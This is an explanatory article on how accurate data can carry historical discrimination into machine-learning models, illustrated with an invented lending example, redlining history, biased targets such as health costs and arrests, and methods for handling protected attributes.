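# Historical bias in accurate data and the misuse of protected attributes in machine learning

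## How an accurate dataset can carry discrimination

Historical bias in machine learning is harm that a model reproduces from the world as it is or was, even when the people who gathered the data measured and sampled correctly. In machine learning, a computer fits a statistical model to thousands of old records, and an organization uses the model to make predictions about new people. Banks use such predictions to decide who gets a loan, and employers use them to sort job applications. If discrimination shaped the lives that the records describe, the model can pass the effects of that discrimination on to new applicants, even if the records are accurate and nobody meant any harm.

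A second, related problem is that keeping protected attributes out of a model, the obvious precaution, often achieves less than people expect. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race, sex, age or nationality, for which the law forbids or limits discrimination, and they vary by jurisdiction. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute in London, gives the list in the UK's Equality Act 2010: age, disability, sex, race (including color, nationality and ethnic or national origin), religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, marriage or civil partnership, and pregnancy or maternity leave. The European Convention on Human Rights has a different list, which includes language, political opinion, property and birth.

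### Features, labels and base rates

A lender that wants to predict repayment starts with a table of past borrowers, one row per person. The columns that describe a borrower before the loan, such as income or savings, are *features*. The outcome to predict, here whether the borrower repaid, is the *target*, and each person's recorded outcome is their *label*. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The lender then uses the model to predict the labels of new applicants from their features.

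The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome. If 780 people out of 1,000 repay, the base rate of repayment is 78%. A *proxy* is a variable that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it in a model. In a segregated city, a home address is a proxy for race.

### Two groups of borrowers

In an invented example, two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 loan applicants. People with high savings repay 90% of the time and people with low savings repay 50% of the time, regardless of group. The groups differ only in their number of high savers. A has 700 and B has 300, because lenders long refused mortgages to B's families, who then had less property to build wealth from and less to pass on.

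| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High savers | 700 | 300 |
| High savers who would repay (90%) | 630 | 270 |
| Low savers | 300 | 700 |
| Low savers who would repay (50%) | 150 | 350 |
| Everyone who would repay | 780 | 620 |
| Base rate of repayment | 78% | 62% |
| Share approved if only high savers get loans | 70% | 30% |

The lender trains a model on savings without seeing anyone's group. The model predicts a 90% chance of repayment for every high saver and a 50% chance for every low saver, and both figures are right on average within each group. A 50% chance of default is too risky for most lenders, so this one lends only to high savers and approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B.

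Repayment rates in A and B differ by 16 percentage points, but approval rates differ by 40. The approval gap is larger because the lender uses a yes-or-no rule, which rejects an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying just as it rejects one with no chance. The lender therefore turns away 350 people in B who would have repaid, against 150 in A. It can't identify them, because savings don't distinguish the low savers who will repay from those who won't. Savings are also a proxy for group here. Of the 1,000 high savers, 700 belong to A, and of the 1,000 low savers, 700 belong to B, so guessing an applicant's group from savings alone would be right 70% of the time.

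If B's families had received mortgages on the same terms and ended up with 700 high savers, the same model and cutoff would approve 70% of both groups. The whole disparity comes from the savings column, even though every entry in it is accurate.

### Why more data helps one model and not another

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) argues against blaming every such outcome on "biased data", because the phrase covers faults with different causes and remedies. It distinguishes seven sources of harm over the life of a machine-learning system. Historical, representation and measurement bias arise while people are producing the data, and the other four arise while a team builds, tests and uses the model.

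In their hypothetical opening example, a medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses more of them in women. She suspects that the records contain too few women who had heart attacks, so she finds more and retrains the model, and its performance for women improves. A co-worker who is hiring lab technicians builds a model to predict from a résumé whether a candidate is suitable, using people's ratings of earlier candidates as labels. The model marks far fewer women than men as suitable. He also collects many more examples of women, but the gap remains.

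The heart-attack model suffered from *representation bias*: the sample under-represented part of the population, and the model worked badly for that part. The hiring model suffered from *measurement bias*, the error that arises when a recorded feature or label is a poor or uneven stand-in for what it is meant to measure. The ratings stood in for ability. If the raters marked women down, every additional rated woman brought the same error into the dataset with her. (Suresh and Guttag call a stand-in of this sort a "proxy" as well, which invites confusion with a proxy for race or sex.)

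Suresh and Guttag write that historical bias "arises even if data is perfectly measured and sampled". The lending example is a case of it, because measuring savings better would not fix the savings column. Old prejudice presumably lies behind the ratings in the hiring example too, but that model's problem was one of measurement, and a fair test of the candidates' skill would have fixed it.

Their notation defines the difference precisely. Let *X* be the true features and *Y* the true outcomes across the whole population. A sampling function *s* selects the people who enter the dataset. Two measuring functions, *r* and *t*, turn their true features and outcomes into the recorded versions, *X′* and *Y′*, and the model uses only the recorded versions. Representation bias is a fault in *s* or in the choice of population to sample from. Measurement bias is a fault in *r* or *t*. Historical bias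 is in the distribution of *X* and *Y* themselves, so it exists before anyone collects data.

Gathering more data in the same way changes only *s*, so it fixed the heart-attack model but not the hiring model. It wouldn't help the lender either, because another 10,000 applicants from B would add 3,000 high savers and 7,000 low savers, and the approval rate would stay at 30%. Suresh and Guttag leave open the option of over-sampling or under-sampling on purpose, so that the training data no longer match the world. Choosing to depart from an accurate picture has to be justified on grounds other than a need for more data.

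They also warn that the categories overlap. If many families in B kept their money in informal savings clubs that banks have no record of, the savings column would understate what B has, and the lender would have measurement bias as well as historical bias. If the lender's old files held only twenty borrowers from B, its estimate of how often they repay could be badly off, adding representation bias.

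The idea is older than the term. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used "preexisting bias" for bias that exists in society before a computer system is designed. Suresh and Guttag say this might correspond to their historical bias when it describes stereotypes in datasets. They focus mostly on stereotypes, and their worked example is the association of words like "nurse" with women. Their definition also covers the lending case, where the harm is of a different type, a withheld loan.

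The definition leaves open when a difference between groups counts as bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes this condition in its own definition, under which historical bias occurs when a variable relevant to some task depends on a sensitive characteristic and in principle should not. Savings data alone cannot settle whether it should. On a view that the literature labels "what you see is what you get", the 700 and the 300 are facts about two groups and a legitimate ground for treating them differently. Calling the gap a bias requires the further assumption that the groups would have been equal had the world treated them equally. In the invented case, the refused mortgages support that assumption, but with real data someone has to find out what happened.

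### How exclusion reached the savings column

In 1934 the US Congress created the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages that private lenders wrote. In return, the agency required lower interest rates, longer terms and smaller down payments than borrowers could otherwise expect. By 1940 it insured 13% of outstanding mortgage debt on homes for one to four families. Many households could buy a home only if they could get such a loan. Homeowners build equity with each repayment, and they can borrow against that equity or leave it to their children.

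The FHA destroyed its records of where the homes it insured were located. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021) instead uses county mortgage records from Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro, covering more than 16,000 federal loans from the 1930s, with borrowers matched to the census. It finds that the FHA largely stayed out of the poorer urban neighborhoods where the vast majority of Black city residents lived, and did so from the beginning. In Baltimore, only 25 Black households received FHA-insured loans between 1935 and 1940, according to the Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022), a short account of the same research. A large share of the 25 lived in Morgan Park, an upscale Black neighborhood whose covenants barred White occupants.

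The agency's reasoning resembles the lender's. The law required the FHA to insure only "economically sound" loans. Its officials expected house prices to fall wherever a neighborhood's racial makeup changed, so they refused to insure homes in places where it might. Fishback and colleagues think the officials were right about prices, given how White owners and buyers behaved at the time, and that the refusals likely made prices fall further. So officials used an accurate forecast to deny credit, and the denials helped keep it accurate.

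Researchers disagree about the effects of the period's best-known documents, the color-coded maps of the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a sister agency of the FHA that refinanced mortgages in trouble. The maps shaded nearly all Black neighborhoods red, which is why refusing credit to whole districts is called "redlining". Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, studied neighborhoods along the map boundaries and concluded that the maps lowered home ownership and house values and increased segregation in later decades. They found broadly similar results when they compared cities on either side of the population cutoff for having a map. Fishback and colleagues doubt that the maps could have had such large effects, because HOLC had made 90% of its loans before the mapping began, it lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their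 numbers, and the FHA's pattern of mortgage insurance barely changed once the maps existed. They also consider the evidence that private lenders used the maps extremely weak.

Both could be partly right, since one team measured what happened to neighborhoods over decades and the other measured federal lending in the 1930s. Which agency's lines had more effect makes little difference to the savings column. It matters more that the exclusion was never total, since savings and loan associations kept lending to people and districts that the FHA considered ineligible.

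Housing policy is only one cause of today's wealth gap, and probably not the largest. *Wealth of Two Nations* (Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues, 2024) provides the first continuous series of White and Black wealth per person, from 1860 to 2020. On the eve of the Civil War, when most Black Americans were enslaved and could own nothing, White Americans had nearly 60 times as much wealth per person. The ratio fell to 10 by 1920 and to 7 by the 1950s, and has since stayed at about 6. In the paper's model of wealth growth, the ratio would still be 3 to 1 today if both groups had had the same savings rates and capital gains ever since emancipation. A large part of the present gap therefore comes from the inequality that existed at emancipation. The rest reflects unequal conditions since then, first through expropriation, segregation and discrimination in land, labor and credit, and from the 1980s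 increasingly through the stock market, where Black households hold little.

The latest figures show no sign of the gap closing. *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter* (DeSilver, 2026) reports that the median White household had $332,100 in 2025 and the median Black household $36,800, a ratio of nine to one. (This ratio compares typical households, so it differs from the six-to-one ratio of averages per person.) Black median wealth fell 25% in three years while White median wealth rose. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), which presents the survey behind these numbers, also reports that the median income of Black families fell while most other groups gained. A lender's data on applicants' savings therefore reflects recent losses as well as old ones.

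Loan decisions also differ by race. In 2025, 54% of Black credit applicants were refused or offered less than they asked for, more than double the rate for White applicants, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed survey reveals cracks beneath stable surface of US financial health*. This raw comparison does not measure how much of the gap is due to differences in savings.

The best evidence on that point shows that the invented example is too simple. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. American credit bureaus may not use race, income, address or age in a credit score, yet the average score in 2020 was 719 for White people and 621 for Black people. This is consistent with the example, where the lender never sees group. But in the example, high savers in A and B repay equally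 reliably, while real credit scores understate the difference in repayment. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a payment in the following four years, compared with 47% of White borrowers.

Bakker and colleagues also estimate that income and wealth together explain no more than 10–35% of the gap in repayment, whether people are compared by race, family background or hometown. In the example, savings explain all of it. Where people grew up seems to matter more, since childhood surroundings explain at least half of the variation between hometowns, and hardly any of that effect runs through adult income. The researchers suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that children learn ways of handling debt from the people around them, and that shocks such as the failure of the Freedman's Savings Bank, founded for formerly enslaved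 people, may have shaped those habits for generations. There is therefore much stronger evidence that past exclusion shaped the wealth of Black and White families than that wealth determines who repays.

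## Finding out whether the records, the target or the world is the source

When a model favors group A over group B, its builder should find the source of the gap before changing the model. Some of the records may be wrong, or the target may be a poor stand-in for what the decision needs. It is also possible that the records and the target are both right and the groups really differ, as in the lending example. An auditor can correct wrong records and a builder can replace a poor target, but neither repair changes a real difference between the groups.

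### Four questions about the label

Training fits a model to its labels, so the search starts with the labels. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, advises builders to write down the ideal target before they look at any data, by asking what information would help the decision-maker most. The lender, for example, wants to know whether an applicant would repay. The builder can then compare that ideal with the column available in the data.

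1. What does the label record? It can be an event, such as a missed payment, or a cost, such as a year's medical bills, or somebody's past decision. A model trained on decisions imitates the people who made them, much as an admissions program at St George's, a London medical school, repeated its selectors' discrimination.
2. Who produced it, and how? A clerk who copies down a bank transfer has less room for prejudice than a manager who rates "potential".
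3. Did they record it in the same way for every group?
4. Is it the thing the decision needs?

If people recorded the data unevenly, the fault is in the records. If they recorded the label correctly but it measures the wrong thing, the fault is in the target. If people recorded both the label and the features correctly, both measure the right things, and the sample is large enough, the remaining disparity comes from the world. Often there is more than one source.

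Predictors that seem unrelated to the outcome can be a sign of a poor target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* mentions a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all helped to predict stroke. None of them is relevant to strokes, but all are signs of a patient who uses a lot of health care, so the model had partly learned to predict who sees doctors.

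Loan records are incomplete because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes this as the selective labels problem. A lender that has only approved high savers has no labels for low savers and can't discover that half of them would repay. A decision can also change the outcome being predicted, which is one of several complications that *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists. If a hospital gives a patient extra care and she stays well, her record looks like that of someone who never needed the care.

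### A tenth of B's repayments recorded as defaults

As an example of a recording error, suppose the lender once lent to all 2,000 applicants, so everyone has a label, and the branch serving group B wrongly recorded one in ten of its customers' repayments as defaults. Nothing else in the example changes.

| Share who repaid | Group A | Group B, in truth | Group B, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| High savers | 630 of 700 (90%) | 270 of 300 (90%) | 243 of 300 (81%) |
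| Low savers | 150 of 300 (50%) | 350 of 700 (50%) | 315 of 700 (45%) |
| Everyone | 780 of 1,000 (78%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 558 of 1,000 (55.8%) |

The recorded gap in base rates is 22.2 percentage points. The world accounts for 16 of them and the branch for the other 6.2.

The lender sees only the recorded columns. Its best clue is that people with equal savings now seem to repay at different rates depending on their group. Among high savers, the recorded rate is 81% for B and 90% for A. B's rate is nine tenths of A's at both levels of savings, because the branch lost the same fraction of repayments at each, and this constant ratio is another clue.

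It is still only a hint. Suppose instead that the branch made no mistakes, and that B's high savers hold less secure jobs, which the lender doesn't record, so that only 81% of them repay. If insecure work also lowers the rate among low savers to 45%, the lender gets the same table, and no statistical method can tell from it which explanation is true. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that many causal models could have produced a given dataset, so a modeler also needs experiments, expert knowledge and tests of the assumptions. Real credit files contain a similar gap between Black and White borrowers with equal scores, and Bakker and colleagues looked for its causes in people's upbringing, not in faulty records.

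The lender could settle the matter with evidence from outside the table, by drawing 100 of B's 442 recorded defaults and comparing them with the borrowers' own bank statements. If the branch misfiled repayments, about 14 of the 100 will turn out to have repaid, give or take 7 because of sampling variation, whereas none will if the difference is real. The lender should also check A's defaults and some recorded repayments from each group, since clerks can record a default as a repayment as well as the reverse.

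### What wrong labels do to a model and to tests of its fairness

The harm from the misfiled repayments depends on the model's other inputs. If the model uses only savings, it can't separate the groups, so it averages their records and predicts an 87.3% chance of repayment for every high saver and 46.5% for every low saver. Part of the error in B's records then affects the predictions for A. If the lender adds a strong proxy for group, such as home address, the model can learn to predict 81% for B's high savers and 90% for A's. A lender that required an 85% chance of repayment would then reject every high saver in B and approve every one in A.

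*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found this pattern after adding increasing amounts of label bias to real datasets. Unfairness rose steeply where the other features were strong proxies for the protected attribute. In two datasets with weak proxies, even the largest amount of label bias made no significant difference.

Label errors also distort some measures of fairness more than others. Suppose the lender keeps its old rule of approving only high savers. Equal opportunity, a common measure, compares approval rates among people who would repay. The lender actually approves 270 of B's 620 repayers, or 43.5%, and the faulty records give the same rate (243 of 558). The false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the lender approves. For B it is actually 7.9% (30 of 380), but the records put it at 12.9% (57 of 442).

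*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) proves that this holds generally for errors of this type. In its model, someone in the disadvantaged group with score *x* has a true chance γ(*x*) of being qualified, but the records show βγ(*x*), with β below 1 (0.9 in the lending variant). A lender that uses the faulty data to set cutoffs for equal approval rates or equal opportunity will still satisfy that rule in reality, but a lender that equalizes false positive rates will not. This is because random misfiling gives the remaining recorded repayers the same distribution of scores as all true repayers, but mixes good borrowers in with the recorded defaulters.

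They tested this on FICO credit scores, treating the repayment rates in the data as true and then lowering the rates for Black borrowers. Without any fairness rule, a profit-maximizing lender rejected all Black applicants even when this error was fairly small. Under the rule of equal false positive rates, the true gap between the groups grew from less than 1 percentage point to about 4. Equal opportunity still held despite the error, but the cutoffs rose for both groups and the lender turned away good borrowers.

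The result depends on the kind of error. If past lenders had instead recorded some of A's defaulters as repayers, the false positive rule would hold and equal opportunity would generally fail. Equal opportunity also fails if misfiling is concentrated among particular borrowers. If all 62 lost repayments in B belonged to low savers, B's recorded approval rate among repayers would be 48.4%, and the lender would look fairer than it is. Errors in a feature such as savings can distort all of these measures. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) raises the same worry about a company that checks its hiring model against past ratings of employees, since the model can pass because the ratings used to test it are biased.

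In one experiment, reweighting the training examples recovered most of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) took a standard set of images of handwritten digits and relabeled a random 20% of the training images as "2". A classifier trained on these labels got 88.18% of the test images right. Reweighting the examples so that the classifier would predict "2" about 10% of the time raised accuracy to 96.16%, compared with 97.85% from training on the true labels.

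That recovery is impressive, but the researchers knew that about 10% of the digits really were twos. In general, their method assumes that the true labels already satisfy whichever fairness rule the user picks. A lender that picked equal rates would be assuming that A and B repay equally often, so the method would treat the entire 22.2-point gap as error, when only 6.2 points of it are. Experiments with injected errors show how much damage a known error does and how well a repair works once someone has correctly described the error, but not how to tell from the data alone whether there is an error.

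### When the records are right and the target is wrong

The best-known case of a faulty target is a health program whose records were accurate. Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex needs extra nursing attention and appointments. These programs are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of these tools using data that outsiders rarely get: its inputs, scores and target, and the patients' later health.

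The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

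The tool predicted its own target, cost, well. Black and White patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs, for example $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anemia than White patients with the same score.

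Both findings can be true because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was still $1,144 among people with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport and time off work, and to strained relations with doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, in which those who saw a Black doctor accepted more preventive care.

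The label recorded cost, and billing systems produced it in the same way for everyone. An auditor who checked every bill would have found nothing wrong. The label failed only the last of the four questions, because the program needed to know who was ill.

To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps used patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which are unavailable when a model makes its prediction, so the increase is not the result of fixing the algorithm, though people often quote it that way.

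In a separate experiment, the researchers measured the effect of changing the target. They trained three models without race, changing only the target, and tested them on patients left out of the training data. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
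|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of patients selected for the program. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so a hospital that mainly wants to save money has a reason to hesitate over the change. But the program works mostly by preventing emergencies, so avoidable costs are a better target for that hospital than total costs.

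Doctors made the final enrollment decisions but corrected little of the bias in the scores. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted illness had been picked.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to change the model's target to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

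### Choosing among targets

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimate that the US Internal Revenue Service audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although it neither collects data on race nor uses it to select returns. Much of the disparity among people who claim the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, comes from the agency's choice to give priority to catching people who claim too much in refundable credits over other ways of underpaying. Elzayn and colleagues find that selecting for total underreported tax instead, with the same number of credit claimants audited, would lower the Black share of audits and detect more noncompliance. Each audit would cost more, because business income is harder to check than whether a child counts as a dependent.

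In both the hospital and the tax agency, the target that produced the disparity also served the stated purpose worse, but a builder can't count on the two problems occurring together. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, observe that an employer may have several targets that suit its business equally well but differ in their effect on protected groups. Targets also differ in how accurately they can be measured for each group, so switching targets can replace one source of disparity with another. For instance, a count of diagnosed conditions would understate illness among people who rarely see a doctor.

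Few teams get to design the ideal label. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they chose targets. The interviewees started from whatever data they had, whereas most textbook advice assumes that researchers define a concept first and then collect data to measure it. They wanted a target to be valid, but also simple, predictable, affordable and usable elsewhere. When one failed, they swapped it for another or merged several outcomes into one, as the hospital software's manufacturer did. Preferring predictable targets is risky here, since costs are easy to predict partly because they follow old patterns of access to care.

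### Arrests as a measure of crime

Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide whom to detain or release. A judge wants to know whether someone will commit another crime, but the usual label is whether the police arrest them again. An arrest depends partly on a police officer's decision, so the label can be an inaccurate record of crime as well as the wrong target. Hospital costs were recorded accurately, and the researchers could compare them with diagnoses, but nobody has a full list of crimes to compare with arrests.

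People commonly expect arrests to overstate crime by Black people. There is ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for offenses that police go looking for, such as drug and traffic offenses. Many researchers therefore prefer arrests for violence, where officers have less discretion. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) presents this as a choice between plentiful data and scarcer but more meaningful data.

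Arrest records for violent crime are also distorted, and the distortion can be in the opposite direction. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for robbery, at 36% against 19%, and small for rape and murder.

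Most of it came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but Memphis had half of Tennessee's cases with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that communities with good reason to distrust the police cooperate less. Their data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The data also leave out crimes that nobody reported, and some police agencies may not submit incidents that end without an arrest.

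A risk score trained on violent arrests could understate the danger from offenders in places where police solve few cases, while one trained on all arrests could overstate it for people in heavily policed neighborhoods. Auditors face the same difficulty when they compare Black and White defendants with equal arrest histories, because the defendants' conduct may still differ. If police make an arrest for one in ten offenses by one group and one in twenty by another, two arrests suggest 20 offenses in the first group and 40 in the second. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) applies this arithmetic to people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, using arrest rates from national surveys about crime victims and drug use. Its results therefore depend on the accuracy of those surveys and on the assumption that national rates apply locally.

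### When no better label exists

When collecting the true outcome for everyone would cost too much, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) recommends collecting it for some people, if possible. The sample may be too small to train a model but large enough to show which model predicts the true outcome best.

They also challenge the habit of giving a model every available feature. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again. But people there need fewer offenses to get the same record, so if neighborhood has little effect on behavior, that person has probably committed fewer crimes and is less likely to reoffend. Adding neighborhood to the model therefore makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

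Formally, let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the recorded one, *X* the features already in the model and *Z* the feature under consideration. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that a model trained on *Y′* predicts *Y* better, or at least no worse, without *Z* if

sign Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) = −sign Cov(*Y′*, *Z* | *X*).

In words, among people who are alike on *X*, the feature goes up with either the true or the recorded outcome and down with the other. The builder can calculate the right-hand side from the data, but the left-hand side involves the unseen true outcome, so its sign has to come from knowledge of the subject. The proof assumes that predictions are linear in *Z*. If the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random noise unrelated to any feature, more features do help.

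Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated the benefit with a synthetic copy of the hospital data that the original team had released. They trained two models to predict cost, the flawed target. One used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every program size, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients.

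Even without true labels, a builder can work out how much a model's predictions depend on the unknown error in the records. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) builds the recording process into the statistical model. This improves the predictions when people know a good deal about how the errors arise, and when they know little, it shows how much the predictions change with the assumptions.

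The lender can do a simple version by hand. Suppose it can't check any bank statements but believes the branch misfiled the same fraction *e* of repayments at every level of savings. The true repayment rate among B's high savers is then 81% divided by (1 − *e*). If *e* is 10%, that rate is 90%, the same as A's. The rate can't exceed 100%, so *e* can be at most 19%. At that limit, B's overall repayment rate would be 68.9%, well below A's 78%, so this kind of misfiling can't explain the whole gap. If the branch lost mostly low savers' payments, this limit wouldn't apply, and the lender would need to learn how the branch keeps its books.

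Sometimes the range of plausible answers is too wide to act on. Some of the data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had dropped projects because they could not build a good enough target from the data they had.

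## Why deleting the protected attribute does not remove the discrimination

When discrimination has shaped the labels or the features, a builder can delete the column for race, sex or nationality, but a learning algorithm can in effect recreate that column from the others. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives this as the reason few researchers favor deletion, an approach known as *blindness* or *treatment parity*. How much the algorithm recreates depends on the other columns.

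### How savings take over part of the effect of group

Suppose the lender has no repayment records and trains instead on the verdicts of its former loan officers, who marked each of the 2,000 applicants as a good or a bad risk. In group A the officers were right on average: they passed 90% of high savers and 50% of low savers. They marked B down by 10 percentage points at equal savings, and so passed only 80% and 40%, although B's savers repay just as reliably as A's. The share they passed is

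0.5 + 0.4 × (high savings) − 0.1 × (group B),

where each bracket equals 1 if the applicant fits the description and 0 otherwise. A model trained on savings and group finds these three numbers.

Now the lender deletes the group column and retrains the model. The 1,000 high savers are 700 people from A, whom the officers passed 90% of the time, and 300 from B, whom they passed 80% of the time, so the overall pass rate for high savers is 87%. The 1,000 low savers are 300 people from A, passed 50% of the time, and 700 from B, passed 40% of the time, so their overall pass rate is 43%. The estimated effect of savings has risen from 40 points to 44. The extra 4 points come from the officers' prejudice against B, which is now included in the estimated effect of savings because 70% of low savers belong to B, compared with 30% of high savers.

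Economists call this *omitted-variable bias*. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, apply the standard formula for it to protected attributes:

weight without the attribute = β₂ + β₃α.

β₂ is the feature's weight when the attribute is in the model, β₃ is the attribute's weight, and α is how much the attribute changes with the feature. For the lender, α is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so deleting the attribute changes the weight on savings from 0.4 to 0.4 + (−0.1)(−0.4) = 0.44. The second term is zero only if the attribute has zero weight or is uncorrelated with the feature. The formula is arithmetic, so it holds whether or not savings affect the outcome.

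Deleting group removes most of the prejudice in this case, because savings are a fairly weak proxy for group. A stronger proxy brings back much more of it, as home address did with the misfiled repayments. Suppose the lender also records whether applicants live in a certain district, which is home to 90% of B and 10% of A at each level of savings. The officers ignored addresses, but a linear model trained on savings and district, without group, takes 7.5 points off anyone who lives in the district. If the lender approves people who score at least 83%, it approves the 660 high savers outside the district and rejects the 340 inside it. Seventy of those 340 belong to A, and the model lowers their scores because most of B lives in the same district.

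### Training with the attribute, then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed training the model with the protected attribute included, so that the other features don't stand in for it. When the model scores applicants, the builder sets the attribute to its population average for everyone. Half of the lender's applicants belong to B, so everyone gets a group value of 0.5 and loses 5 points. High savers score 85% and low savers 45%, whatever their group, and the effect of savings is 40 points again. The district's weight falls to zero, because district predicted the verdicts only through its correlation with group.

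| Model | Average score, A | Average score, B | Gap in points | Approved at a cutoff of 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings and group | 78.0% | 52.0% | 26.0 | 70% of A, none of B |
| Savings only | 73.8% | 56.2% | 17.6 | 70% of A, 30% of B |
| Savings and district | 76.3% | 53.7% | 22.6 | 63% of A, 3% of B |
| Trained with group, then averaged | 73.0% | 57.0% | 16.0 | 70% of A, 30% of B |

The remaining 16 points come from the difference in savings. A has 40 more high savers per 100 people than B, and high savings add 40 points. Pope and Sydnor's method removes the effect of the officers' prejudice but leaves the effect of the refused mortgages, so it can correct a model for biased verdicts but not for historical bias in a feature.

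Yang and Dobbie's invented example shows the same pattern. In it, a model predicts the risk that each of 50 Black and 50 White defendants will miss a court date. Eight in ten of the Black defendants have a criminal record, compared with three in ten of the White defendants. A record adds 54.1 points to the predicted risk when the model includes race and 70.7 points when it doesn't. The average predicted risk is 80% for Black defendants and 20% for White defendants when the model includes race, 67% and 32% when the builder deletes it, and 64% and 37% under Pope and Sydnor's method. Most of the gap that remains after deletion also remains under Pope and Sydnor's method, because it reflects the difference in records. Yang and Dobbie also tested the method on New York City pretrial data and report that it would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly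 used tools.

They propose a second method, which trains on White defendants only and applies the resulting weights to everyone. This makes sense when one group's records are more trustworthy. The lender would train on A, whose verdicts were accurate, and score high savers at 90% and low savers at 50%, their true repayment rates. Averaging scores everyone 5 points too low.

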